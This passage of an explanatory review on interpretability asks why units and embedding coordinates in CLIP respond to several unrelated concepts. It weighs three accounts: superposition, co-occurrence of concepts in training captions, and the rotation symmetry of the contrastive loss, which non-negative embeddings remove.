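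Training can find a code like this one. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer of their network and gave it five neurons and ten features. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature and the network dropped the rest. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several. When each feature was present at most 4 percent of the time, every feature used a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. These were the best results from 1,000 training runs at each setting. The researchers warn that the task was artificial, since the network only had to copy its input and gained nothing from the ReLU.

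In a harder task, whether the network shared neurons between features depended on the training loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, about two of which were active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features perfectly and ignored the rest, without sharing neurons between features. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. To check that these patterns of activation carried the information, they moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons. In every case, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature.

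Sparse features and a shortage of neurons do not always produce sharing, because the loss also matters. Neither toy study tested CLIP's contrastive loss, which differs from the losses they used.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

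$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each of two opposite features has 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. The pentagon spends its full budget of 2, but the six concepts above have 1/2 each and use only 3 of their 4 dimensions. Part of the budget goes to waste because activations that are never negative all point partly the same way.

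The best way to allocate a fixed amount of capacity is to keep giving more to the feature where it would reduce the loss most, until a little more would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. The most important features reach the maximum capacity of 1 and get their own dimensions, the least important get no capacity, and those in between share dimensions only if extra capacity has diminishing returns.

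Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs, with independent features. There, a feature of importance $v_i$ shares when

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

The cutoff $\lambda$ depends on how many dimensions are available. The number $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the feature values, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. When $\kappa$ is 3 or below, there is no range of importance in which features share dimensions, so every feature gets a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, the kurtosis is one divided by the probability that it is present. Features present 1 percent of the time therefore have a kurtosis of 100, and they share dimensions if their importance is between about $\lambda/50$ and $\lambda$.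 Features present more than a third of the time don't share dimensions.

If CLIP behaved like these models, common and useful concepts would each have their own direction, while rarer concepts would share directions.

### Reading the features back

A shared code is useful only if something can read it. The number of dimensions this takes depends on the decoder and on $k$, the largest number of features present at once. Shi and colleagues compare four kinds of decoder:

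| Decoder | Dimensions needed for $d$ features, at most $k$ present |
|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | Roughly $k^2 \log d$ |
| Linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function | Depends on the function and the inputs |
| Sparse optimization | Roughly $k \log(d/k)$, if the directions are suitable |
| Any decoder at all | Fails if two possible inputs give identical activations |

The first row comes from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They proved that about this many dimensions are enough and that no arrangement of directions can work with far fewer. The required width depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so a layer can hold vastly more features than it has dimensions, even with a linear readout. But doubling $k$, the number of features present together, roughly quadruples the width needed.

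Sparse optimization finds the combination of features that produces the observed activations with the smallest total strength. It can succeed where the simple readout fails. For example, a ship and a violin together give (2, 1, 1, 0) in the four-neuron code, from which the simple readout detects a ship, a violin, a pizza and a cactus. Sparse optimization finds only the ship and the violin, because no other combination of similar total strength produces these activations.

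Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and an activation function to the linear readout hardly changes the width it needs. This is compatible with the ship-and-car example, in which a ReLU helped greatly, because the two results use different standards. Garg and colleagues require a correct reading for every allowed combination of features, including the rare picture with both a ship and a car. The ReLU improves the average result by failing only on such pictures.

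### Which concepts should share

The ship-and-car calculation assumed that the two appear independently. More generally, if they appear together in a fraction $q$ of images, sharing one dimension gives a loss of $2q$, compared with $p$ for dropping one of them. Two concepts that never appear together can therefore share a dimension without loss, but once more than half of all ship pictures contain a car, sharing is worse than dropping one. So if most features are independent and sparse, the best partners are the exceptions that appear together even less often than chance.

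Elhage and colleagues saw this happen. They gave a network two dimensions and two pairs of features, with the members of each pair never present together. It put the members of each pair in opposite directions, so that they shared a dimension. When the members of each pair were always present together, it made them perpendicular instead. (With too little room to do that, related concepts can share for another reason, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that correlated features can help to reconstruct one another.)

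For neurons that cannot go negative, the prediction is safer for groups of neurons than for single ones. Any two of the six concepts above cause errors when they appear together, so any two of them should rarely do so. But the pairs that no decoder can recover, such as ship and owl, are the ones that share no neuron.

The mixtures researchers have found seem to fit this account. Cat faces and car fronts seldom appear together, and neither do Philadelphia and the Philippines. But this is weak support, because the same is true of almost any two concepts picked at random. A proper test would compare pairs of concepts that share a unit with random pairs of equally common concepts. Superposition of independent features predicts that the pairs sharing a unit appear together less often. If they appear together more often, that would count against this version of the account and favor an explanation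 based on co-occurrence.

### Does CLIP have too many concepts for its width?

CLIP's embedding has between 512 and about a thousand dimensions, depending on the version. The captions it learned from mention people, places, brands, animals, artistic styles and much else. Nobody knows how many separate features this amounts to, but there are plausibly many thousands, most of them absent from any given picture. These are the conditions under which the toy networks made features share dimensions.

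A rough calculation suggests that such a code could work. Suppose 10,000 concepts have random directions in 512 dimensions, ten of them are present at full strength, and a concept counts as present if its inner product with the embedding exceeds 0.5. Typical interference is then about 0.14, and about two of the 9,990 absent concepts will wrongly count as present. With 20 concepts present, the number of false positives rises to nearly 60, or about ten if the embedding has 768 dimensions. Crowding therefore depends as much on how many concepts a typical picture contains as on how many exist.

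CLIP compares an image with a caption by an inner product, so its readout of the final embedding is linear and has no ReLU to remove negative interference. The loss may have a similar effect, because negative interference only lowers the similarity of wrong captions, which the loss does not penalize.

Superposition explains mixed neurons less neatly than mixed embedding coordinates. Each MLP layer has more neurons than its input vector has entries, so the shortage of dimensions is greatest in the embedding. But embedding coordinates would probably be mixed even without a shortage, so neurons are the better test of the account. Superposition can still explain mixed neurons if there are enough concepts, but the explanation then depends more on how many there actually are.

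### The missing count

The main objection is that no one has shown that CLIP has more recoverable features than dimensions. Mixed neurons alone are not enough evidence, because they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Supporters can reply that mixed neurons were never the main evidence. The toy networks show that sharing dimensions among concepts improves performance under certain conditions, and CLIP appears to meet most of them. Supporters can also point out that ViT-B/32 sorts pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet categories with an embedding of only 512 dimensions. This doesn't establish that CLIP has more features than dimensions, though, because categories need not be separate features. Ten independent yes-or-no properties are enough to tell 1,024 categories apart.

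Interference may also make a model easier to fool. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment on a synthetic task in which successful attacks fell to zero out of 1,000 once the network had a dimension for every class. The images that fooled CLIP by exploiting a neuron's unrelated concepts fit this pattern. But Elhage and colleagues note that such attacks also have good explanations that do not involve superposition.

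Counting the features in a layer directly would require a list of candidate features, a type of decoder and a tolerance for error. Shi and colleagues define a "packing degree" as the number of features that one decoder can recover, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would show that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Crabbé and colleagues used 1,197 labeled concepts, enough to attempt this count on a 512-dimensional embedding, but they ranked images along one direction at a time and did not try to recover all the concepts together.

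The result would depend largely on the choice of decoder and tolerance. For 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance in 512 dimensions, a bound given by Shi and colleagues implies that even the best linear decoder leaves at least 49 percent of the variance unexplained on average. Such a decoder could still be good at detecting whether a concept is present. A concept found in 1 percent of pictures has a variance of only about 0.01, so an estimate that was off by 0.1 on every picture would explain none of the variance, but a cutoff at 0.5 would classify every picture correctly.

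A more powerful decoder avoids this limit but might compute a concept that CLIP itself never represents. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a linear readout can recover every pairwise combination of inputs even from some networks with random weights. Any count of CLIP's concepts would therefore require that the same decoder fail on an untrained copy of the model.

No study published by late 2026 appears to have counted CLIP's features. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues listed an inventory of a trained network's features as an open problem, and in November *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) offers the nearest substitute, an estimate of "effective features" per neuron based on how evenly activity is spread over the latents of a sparse autoencoder. By that measure, a network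 with 1,000 interpretable features might have only 50 effective ones if most are rarely active. The estimate describes how much room the activity needs, and it depends on the autoencoder having found the right features.

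## The data account: concepts that appear together in images and captions

Cakes are food and candles give light, but photographs of birthday parties often show both, and their captions often mention both. A model trained on such data may therefore learn to associate them. According to the data account, concepts share a unit because they appeared together in training, even if their meanings are unrelated. Superposition of independent concepts would instead favor putting concepts that rarely appear together on one dimension, because they would interfere with each other least.

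### Pointwise mutual information

Testing either claim requires a measure of how strongly two concepts go together. A raw count of shared captions is misleading, because a common word shares captions with almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

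Here $p(a)$ is the share of captions that contain word $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both words.

Suppose that out of a million captions, 5,000 contain "cake", 2,000 contain "candle" and 400 contain both. If the words were independent, about 10 captions would contain both (0.005 × 0.002 × 1,000,000). The actual count is 40 times higher, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7. If "white" appears in 80,000 captions and also shares 400 with "cake", that is the number expected by chance, so the PMI is 0. Pairs that appear together less often than chance have a negative PMI.

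### Sharing a dimension by pointing the same way

In the earlier example, ships and cars shared one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, which works well if they rarely appear together. Concepts that often appear together can share a dimension by pointing the same way. Suppose cakes and candles each appear in a fraction $p$ of pictures and appear together in a fraction $q$. The network stores the number of the two that are present and estimates each concept as half of that number. If both are present, both estimates are 1, which is correct. If only one is present, both estimates are 0.5, and the squared errors add up to 0.5. Only one is present in a fraction $2(p-q)$ of pictures, so the average loss is $p-q$.

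Opposite directions give a loss of $2q$, so using the same direction is better when $q$ exceeds $p/3$, meaning that more than a third of cake pictures contain candles. If each concept appears in 1 percent of pictures and half of the cake pictures contain candles, the loss is 0.005 for the same direction and 0.01 for either opposite directions or dropping one concept. The unit that results from using the same direction responds to both cakes and candles because, in this data, each predicts the other fairly well.

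This form of the data account still depends on a shortage of dimensions, which forces the two concepts to share them. Toy networks with enough dimensions gave correlated features perpendicular directions, which allow the network to read each feature exactly. The data account adds a prediction about which concepts will share dimensions.

### A network trained on bags of words

To study realistic correlations, Lucas Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing prepositions and other very common words. They merged every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one sample, a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words appear. This list is called a "bag of words" because it leaves out word order. The networks had the same form as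 the earlier toy models, with $m$ dimensions in the middle, and were trained on about 1.6 million samples.

The usual view treats interference as noise that the ReLU must remove. But when features are correlated, interference can help. For the best possible network without a ReLU, and with each word's average subtracted, the interference on word $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j = \left(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)f_i - \varepsilon_i$$

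where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error that remains in the reconstruction. If $m$ dimensions can capture all the variation in the data, the error is zero, and interference supplies exactly the part of the signal that the word's own direction leaves out. Cakes and candles that always appeared together would be a simple case. Each would get half of its reading from its own direction and half from the other's.

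This arrangement also needs much smaller weights. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature it represents, so the sum of its squared weights is about $d$, the number of features. The best network without a ReLU instead projects the data onto $m$ dimensions. Its matrix $W^\top W$ has $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the sum of the squared weights is the sum of these eigenvalues:

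$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) = m$$

With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 for filtering and 200 for projection. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, therefore favors projection.

The results fit this argument. In a network with 200 dimensions, the directions of words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, so it shows the trend more clearly than the size of the trend.

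"December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which helped when both words were in a passage. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members fairly well in real passages but hardly at all when each was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false signal, so this suppression and the help from surrounding words can both work on the same word.

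In at least one network, most of the words that could be recovered still required filtering. Prieto and colleagues tested how well a decoder without a ReLU could recover each word at 800 dimensions. By their threshold, it recovered 522 words, all among the most frequent. Another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder.

### Does correlation pull concepts together or push them apart?

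Another toy experiment, by some of the same researchers, seems to contradict these results. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify which of seven classes had the most evidence in the input, using only two dimensions. When they made evidence for two classes tend to appear together, the networks represented those classes in perpendicular directions.

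The number of available dimensions explains part of the difference. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle like the months of the year, so that neighbors tended to appear together. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, with neighbors side by side. Those with six to ten placed the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and those with 12 kept every feature separate. The bag-of-words networks changed in a similar way as they grew wider, although not all at once. The months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still overlapped.

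The task probably matters too. If cakes and candles usually appear together, a network can confuse them somewhat and still rebuild its input adequately. The same confusion causes errors when the task is to determine which of the two has more evidence, because the network has to tell them apart in the pictures that contain both.

CLIP's task is closer to the second kind. At the invented rate of 5,000 per million, a batch of 32,768 captions would contain about 164 that mention cake, and about 13 of those would also mention candles. CLIP can better match a picture of a plain cake to its own caption if it represents the absence of candles. The contrastive loss therefore somewhat rewards keeping even strongly associated concepts separate.

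### From word counts to units in CLIP

The bag-of-words experiment is about directions, but it is relevant to CLIP's units because concepts with similar directions tend to share units whichever axes the model uses. If the directions for cakes and candles have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their weights along a randomly chosen axis also have a correlation of 0.8, so an axis that responds strongly to cakes will usually respond to candles too. A suitable rotation removes mixing that comes only from badly aligned axes, but not mixing that comes from similar directions.

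Some of the conditions carry over to CLIP. OpenAI trained it with weight decay, and captions, like Wikipedia passages, contain correlated words. A bag of words is also a less crude model of a caption than it sounds. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) likens CLIP to such a model, though only for matching across images and text. Nobody knows whether CLIP is as short of dimensions as a network with 50 words for each one. The clusters faded when that ratio fell to 12.5 words per dimension.

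A more basic difficulty is that the clusters mostly contain words with related meanings. Sports words appear with other sports words, and "December" appears with "Christmas". A unit that responded to a whole cluster would therefore seem to have a single theme. The experiment shows that a network can benefit when correlated features overlap, but it is less informative about concepts that seem unrelated.

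### Caption statistics and CLIP's accuracy

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) provides direct evidence that co-occurrence in captions affects CLIP. Qu and Xie studied a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. They reduced the words in the captions to their dictionary forms, removed very common ones such as "the", and kept those that appeared more than 10,000 times. They then calculated the PMI of every pair of the remaining 21,718 words.

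They then chose 200,000 pairs in which one word named an ImageNet category and the other named something else that a picture could show. The pairs covered the full range of PMI and included some whose words never appeared together in a caption. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator turned it into a picture. They then tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet category in each picture.

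Accuracy rose steadily with PMI (correlation 0.97). A correlation this high must describe averages over groups of pictures, because CLIP's answer to a single picture is either right or wrong. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5 percent of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5 percent with the lowest. PMI adjusts for how common each word is, so rare words are unlikely to explain the gap.

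Image generators may draw unusual combinations badly, which could also lower accuracy. Qu and Xie therefore pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation was lower, at 0.75, but there was still a 10-point gap in accuracy. A pasted object lowered accuracy more if it rarely appeared in captions with the main object than if it often did.

LLaVA showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on questions about pictures rose with the PMI of the words in the question and answer, with a gap of 15 points on each of two benchmarks. It was more likely to answer "yes" correctly when the words in a question often appeared together, which suggests that it relied partly on the association rather than the picture.

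None of this shows that two concepts share a unit. CLIP could have one unit for cakes and another for candles, and a later layer could use the candle unit as weak evidence for cake. Accuracy would then depend on co-occurrence even though no unit responded to both concepts. To connect the two findings, a study would have to make the comparison proposed earlier, comparing the PMI of concept pairs that share a unit with that of equally common pairs that do not. It would also have to control for visual similarity, since limes and lemons may share a unit because they look alike. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this for CLIP.

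### Changing which concepts appear together

A stronger test is to change the training data and check whether the model's representations also change. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) did this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, using ResNet-50 classifiers that learned two properties of an image at once, such as a digit and its color. They controlled how many of the possible combinations appeared in training. In the extreme case, every 3 is red and every 7 is blue, so the network can fit the training data without separating digit from color.

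When the networks were trained on less than about 10 percent of the combinations, the two properties remained entangled, and even a classifier trained on examples of every combination could not recover them reliably. With more than about 75 percent, each property contributed nearly separately to the representation, and the average cosine similarity between directions for the two properties fell below 0.2. In a separate test, performance on new combinations remained poor even with up to four times as many images of the same combinations, so which concepts appeared together mattered more than the number of images.

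This is good evidence that pairings in the data can cause directions to overlap, but the classifiers learned from labels rather than captions, and the measurements were of directions rather than individual units. Web data also lacks many combinations. Most of the possible pairs in a grid of nouns and adjectives from LAION-400M never appeared in the dataset, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

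CLIP seems to fall between the two extremes. In a later study, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) found that embeddings from CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model, could be partly broken down into a sum of contributions from separate concepts. These contributions were nearly perpendicular, so any entanglement from missing combinations is far from complete.

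The closest thing to a controlled experiment on CLIP's own units varied the image styles in the training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models either on mostly photographs or on a mixture that also included paintings, sketches and other styles. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the most important latents for each object in each style. With the mixed data, the share of these latents that different styles had in common rose by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 4 for sketches. So the mix of training data can change which images a latent responds to. But a latent that responds to both a photograph and a sketch of a dog is multi-faceted, since both images show the same concept. The experiment did not test whether unrelated objects came to share a latent.

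### One word for two things

Captions can also connect concepts that never appear in the same picture. The word "crane" names both a bird and a machine. If a photograph of each has the caption "a crane", training pulls both photographs toward the same target in the shared space. Neither PMI nor a count of objects that appear together in pictures would reveal this link.

How close a shared caption brings two images depends on how well each image matches the text. If both images have a cosine similarity of $s$ with the caption, their similarity with each other must be at least $2s^2-1$. When $s$ is 0.8, the minimum is 0.28, so the two image embeddings must point partly the same way. But LAION-400M includes pairs that CLIP gave a similarity of only 0.3, and at that level the minimum is −0.82, which is hardly a constraint. A shared caption therefore encourages overlap without forcing it. Most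 captions also contain other words, such as "lifting" or "wading", that show whether "crane" means the machine or the bird.

There is some evidence for this effect in CLIP's text encoder. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) studied the version used by the image generator Stable Diffusion and argues that it represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its meanings. Adjusting the text representation, using an estimated direction for each meaning, could change which meaning of a word such as "bat" appeared in the generated image. A coordinate that carries part of both meanings would respond to the word in either sense. These results do not show that photographs of the two things activate the same unit in the image encoder.

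The most detailed measurements come from models that handle only text. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared sentences that used the same word with different meanings, such as a financial bank and a river bank, with sentences that used different words for the same meaning. They studied 407 ambiguous words in nine language models ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, including the largest, sharing a word produced more similar neuron activations than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the effect weakened in later layers, after the model had processed more of the context.

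Ait Hou and Hwa argue that a neuron of this kind should not count as evidence of superposition, because it responds only to the word itself. They conclude that most neurons active for both meanings of a word are of this kind. When they corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for shared words, 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic. They call this a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word.

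The effect may well be weaker in CLIP's image encoder. Ait Hou and Hwa recorded each neuron's activation at the ambiguous word, where a response to the word is almost inevitable. An image encoder usually receives no words, so the link between birds and machines would have to come from training on captions. CLIP does have neurons that connect things with similar names. Goh and colleagues found one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. But these names share letters rather than a whole word, and CLIP could have learned the link from printed text in images. Training the same model on captions in a language that has different words for the two things would be a cleaner test. Spanish, for example, uses "murciélago" for the animal and "bate" for the baseball bat, so a model trained on Spanish captions should not form a unit that responds to both because of their English name.

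### Concepts that seldom appear together

The hardest cases for the data account are units whose concepts rarely share a picture, a caption or a name. Of two polysemantic neurons that Xu and colleagues found in LLaVA's language model, one responded to donuts and carrots, which are both food and could plausibly appear in the same captions. The other responded to people and to a bracket. People appear in so many pictures that they share some with almost everything, but this also limits their PMI with any one object. If 30 percent of captions mention people, no word can appear with them more than 3.3 times as often as expected by chance, so the PMI cannot exceed 1.2.

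The account could still hold for concepts that never appear together, because they may be related through a third. Suppose half of a set of captions say "luxury yacht" and the other half say "luxury cabriolet". For a network with one dimension and no ReLU, the best direction has weights of 0.41 for "yacht", 0.41 for "cabriolet" and 0.82 for "luxury", so the single unit responds equally to both vehicles. This could explain the CLIP neuron for boats and cars, whose leading texts also include a stretch limousine. However, a second dimension would be enough to tell the two vehicles apart, so this explanation also depends on the network having too few dimensions.

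The reply makes the account harder to test. Almost any two concepts appear alongside some third concept, so someone who looks for a link only after finding a mixed neuron will nearly always find one. For the account to be useful, researchers must specify in advance how similar the contexts of two concepts have to be, and then predict which pairs will share a unit.

Superposition offers a simpler explanation of these cases. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the "effective interference" between two features as

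$$I_{ij} = (d_i\cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is how active it is. The second factor is zero for features that are never active together, so their directions can overlap without causing any interference by this measure. In sparse autoencoders trained on a language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that the more constrained designs mainly reduced overlap between latents that were active together. Overlap between the others did little harm, so there was little reason to remove it.

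Both explanations depend on training data, but in opposite ways, so the claim that "the data determines which concepts mix" is consistent with both and rules out very little.

The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 is hard for the data account to explain. The network was trained without captions, so neither shared words nor co-occurrence in text can explain the mixture. Cats and cars sometimes appear in the same photograph, but nobody has shown that they do so more often than many other pairs.

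Labeling may also hide the cases that this account explains best. Researchers would probably label a neuron that responded to cakes, candles and balloons "birthday" and count it as having one concept. The neurons still listed as polysemantic would be those for which nobody could think of a shared setting, which are the ones co-occurrence is least likely to explain.

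## The contrastive-loss account: the objective does not care which axes are used

Superposition and most of the data account require a shortage of dimensions, but the contrastive-loss account applies even when the model has plenty of dimensions. CLIP's loss depends on the embeddings only through the angles between them, so it does not push the model to give each concept its own coordinate.

### Why a rotation changes nothing

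Write $u = W_I x$ for an image's embedding before its length is set to 1, where $W_I$ is the image encoder's final linear map and $x$ is the vector that reaches it. Write $v = W_T y$ for a caption's embedding in the same way. Now take any rotation $R$ of the shared space, which is a matrix with $R^\top R = I$, and replace $W_I$ with $RW_I$ and $W_T$ with $RW_T$. Then

$$(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u^\top R^\top R\,v = u\cdot v, \qquad \lVert Ru\rVert = \lVert u\rVert, \qquad \lVert Rv\rVert = \lVert v\rVert$$

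The rotation changes none of the cosine similarities, so the loss stays the same. The rotated maps have the same size as the originals, so training could have produced them just as well. Weight decay does not favor one version either, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove this for any unconstrained objective that depends only on the similarities or distances between pairs of embeddings. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, point out that supervised contrastive learning, which uses category labels to decide which images should match, has the same symmetry.

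Two concepts in two dimensions show the effect on single coordinates:

| | Dog | Plane | Similarity of dog and plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |

The caption embeddings rotate too, so a dog photo still matches the dog caption perfectly. But the second coordinate, which responded only to planes, now responds equally to dogs and planes. The space has enough dimensions for both concepts, and rotating back would separate them again.

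With more dimensions, coordinates that each represent a single concept become very unlikely unless something favors them. The largest coordinate of a random unit vector in 512 dimensions is about 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the vector's squared length. Each coordinate would therefore carry a little of every concept. The account predicts that CLIP's embedding coordinates are no easier to interpret than random directions in the same space.

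The freedom to rotate CLIP's embeddings without changing the contrastive loss does not explain all the mixing that researchers have measured in them. Crabbé and colleagues counted concepts along singular vectors, which rotate together with the embeddings. Every rotated copy of CLIP would give the same counts, so the freedom to rotate cannot have produced them.

### Perfect learning still leaves the axes open

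Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently well-trained model learns everything about the factors that generated its data except their natural axes. Training a model well is therefore not enough to ensure that it finds those axes.

The analysis assumes that each image is generated from hidden factors, represented as a point $z$ on a sphere. All points are equally likely, and different points always give different images. Matching pairs tend to come from nearby points, because the probability of pairing two points rises exponentially with their dot product. As the number of mismatched examples in the loss grows, minimizing the loss becomes equivalent to matching the encoder's implied distribution of pairs to the true one. The two distributions match only if the dot products between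 embeddings equal those between the hidden factors, up to a constant scale. Only a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, preserves dot products in this way, so the encoder recovers the hidden factors up to such a transformation.

This result is idealized because it concerns a single encoder, whereas CLIP has two, and assumes that concepts are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of web images. Still, it shows that mixed coordinates don't necessarily mean a model has learned poorly. Zimmermann and colleagues also show that the ambiguity can be reduced to the order and signs of the coordinates. This requires a loss based on a suitable distance that changes under rotation, and data whose matching pairs follow the corresponding distribution.

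### Removing the symmetry

Wang and colleagues removed most of the rotations in a simpler way, by forbidding negative numbers in the embedding. Their argument begins with a link between contrastive learning and matrix factorization. They consider models trained on images alone, where a matching pair consists of two altered versions of one picture, such as different crops. Let $P(x,x')$ be the probability that images $x$ and $x'$ form a matching pair, and put these probabilities in a large table after adjusting for how common each image is:

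$$\bar A_{xx'} = \frac{P(x,x')}{\sqrt{P(x)\,P(x')}}$$

For a variant of the loss that is easier to analyze, called the spectral contrastive loss, training is equivalent to minimizing

$$\lVert \bar A - FF^\top\rVert^2$$

where the row of $F$ for image $x$ is its embedding multiplied by $\sqrt{P(x)}$. Expanding the square gives one term that rewards similarity between matching images and another that penalizes similarity between random ones. The embeddings enter only through $FF^\top$, the table of their dot products, which is why rotating them has no effect.

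The entries of $\bar A$ are never negative, so it is natural to require that the entries of $F$ also be non-negative. The dot product of two non-negative vectors is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. Dogs and planes can then have a similarity of zero only if no coordinate is active for both. In the example above, the 45-degree rotation gives planes a coordinate of −0.71, which is no longer allowed. The only change still possible is swapping the two coordinates.

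Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the coordinates, if three conditions hold. The two members of a matching pair must be independent draws from the same underlying class. Every class must have a coordinate available. Each class must also have at least one image that belongs to it alone. These pure images lie on the axes, so a rotation that keeps them non-negative can have no negative entries, and the only such rotations reorder the coordinates. The second condition rules out superposition, in which a model has more classes than coordinates and so has to share coordinates between classes.

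In practice, the change is a ReLU at the end of the encoder. Wang and colleagues added one to SimCLR, a standard contrastive learning method for images, and trained it on three labeled image datasets. About 90 percent of each image's embedding coordinates were then zero, compared with almost none in the ordinary version. Accuracy did not drop. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings scored 69.4 percent with the ReLU and 68.7 percent without it.

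They also measured how much information each coordinate carried that the others did not. The average for the ten best coordinates rose from 0.79 to 5.93, but the average over all coordinates barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48. In another test, they used images from ten categories and formed each matching pair from images in the same category. The non-negative model then concentrated its activity in about ten coordinates, as the theory predicts, while the ordinary model spread its activity over many.

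One of their main measures exaggerates the contrast. "Class consistency" is the share of the images activating a coordinate that belong to its most common category. An ordinary embedding has hardly any exact zeros, so every image counts as activating every coordinate, and the score is at chance even for a coordinate whose strongest responses are all to dogs. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports such chance scores, 10 percent with ten categories and 1 percent with 100. A fairer control would apply a random rotation to each embedding and check whether the images that most strongly activate each coordinate became less coherent. Wang and colleagues show examples in which the top images for one ordinary coordinate include both deer and airplanes, but these examples don't show how common such mixing is.

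The theory extends to CLIP by using a table with images as rows and captions as columns, and factoring it into separate image and text embeddings. Wang and colleagues worked out this version on paper and left experiments for later. (Sparse CLIP, a more recent model, builds sparsity into CLIP's own training.)

### Blue sky behind birds and planes

Even with the non-negativity constraint, most coordinates do not correspond to a single category. Cui and colleagues measured a class consistency of 15 percent for the non-negative version of SimCLR on ImageNet-100. They attribute much of the remaining mixing to backgrounds that different objects share.

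Suppose one coordinate represents blue sky. Two crops of the same bird photograph both contain sky, so the loss raises that coordinate to make them more alike. A bird photograph and a plane photograph also contain sky, but they are a mismatched pair, so the loss lowers the coordinate to make them less alike. Cui and colleagues argue that these opposing gradients nearly cancel on average but vary widely from batch to batch, which keeps the coordinate from coming to represent a single concept.

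To test this, they tracked every coordinate during training on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Coordinates that were active more often had more variable gradients (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.82 over the course of training), and coordinates with more variable gradients were less consistent (correlations of −0.52 to −0.71).

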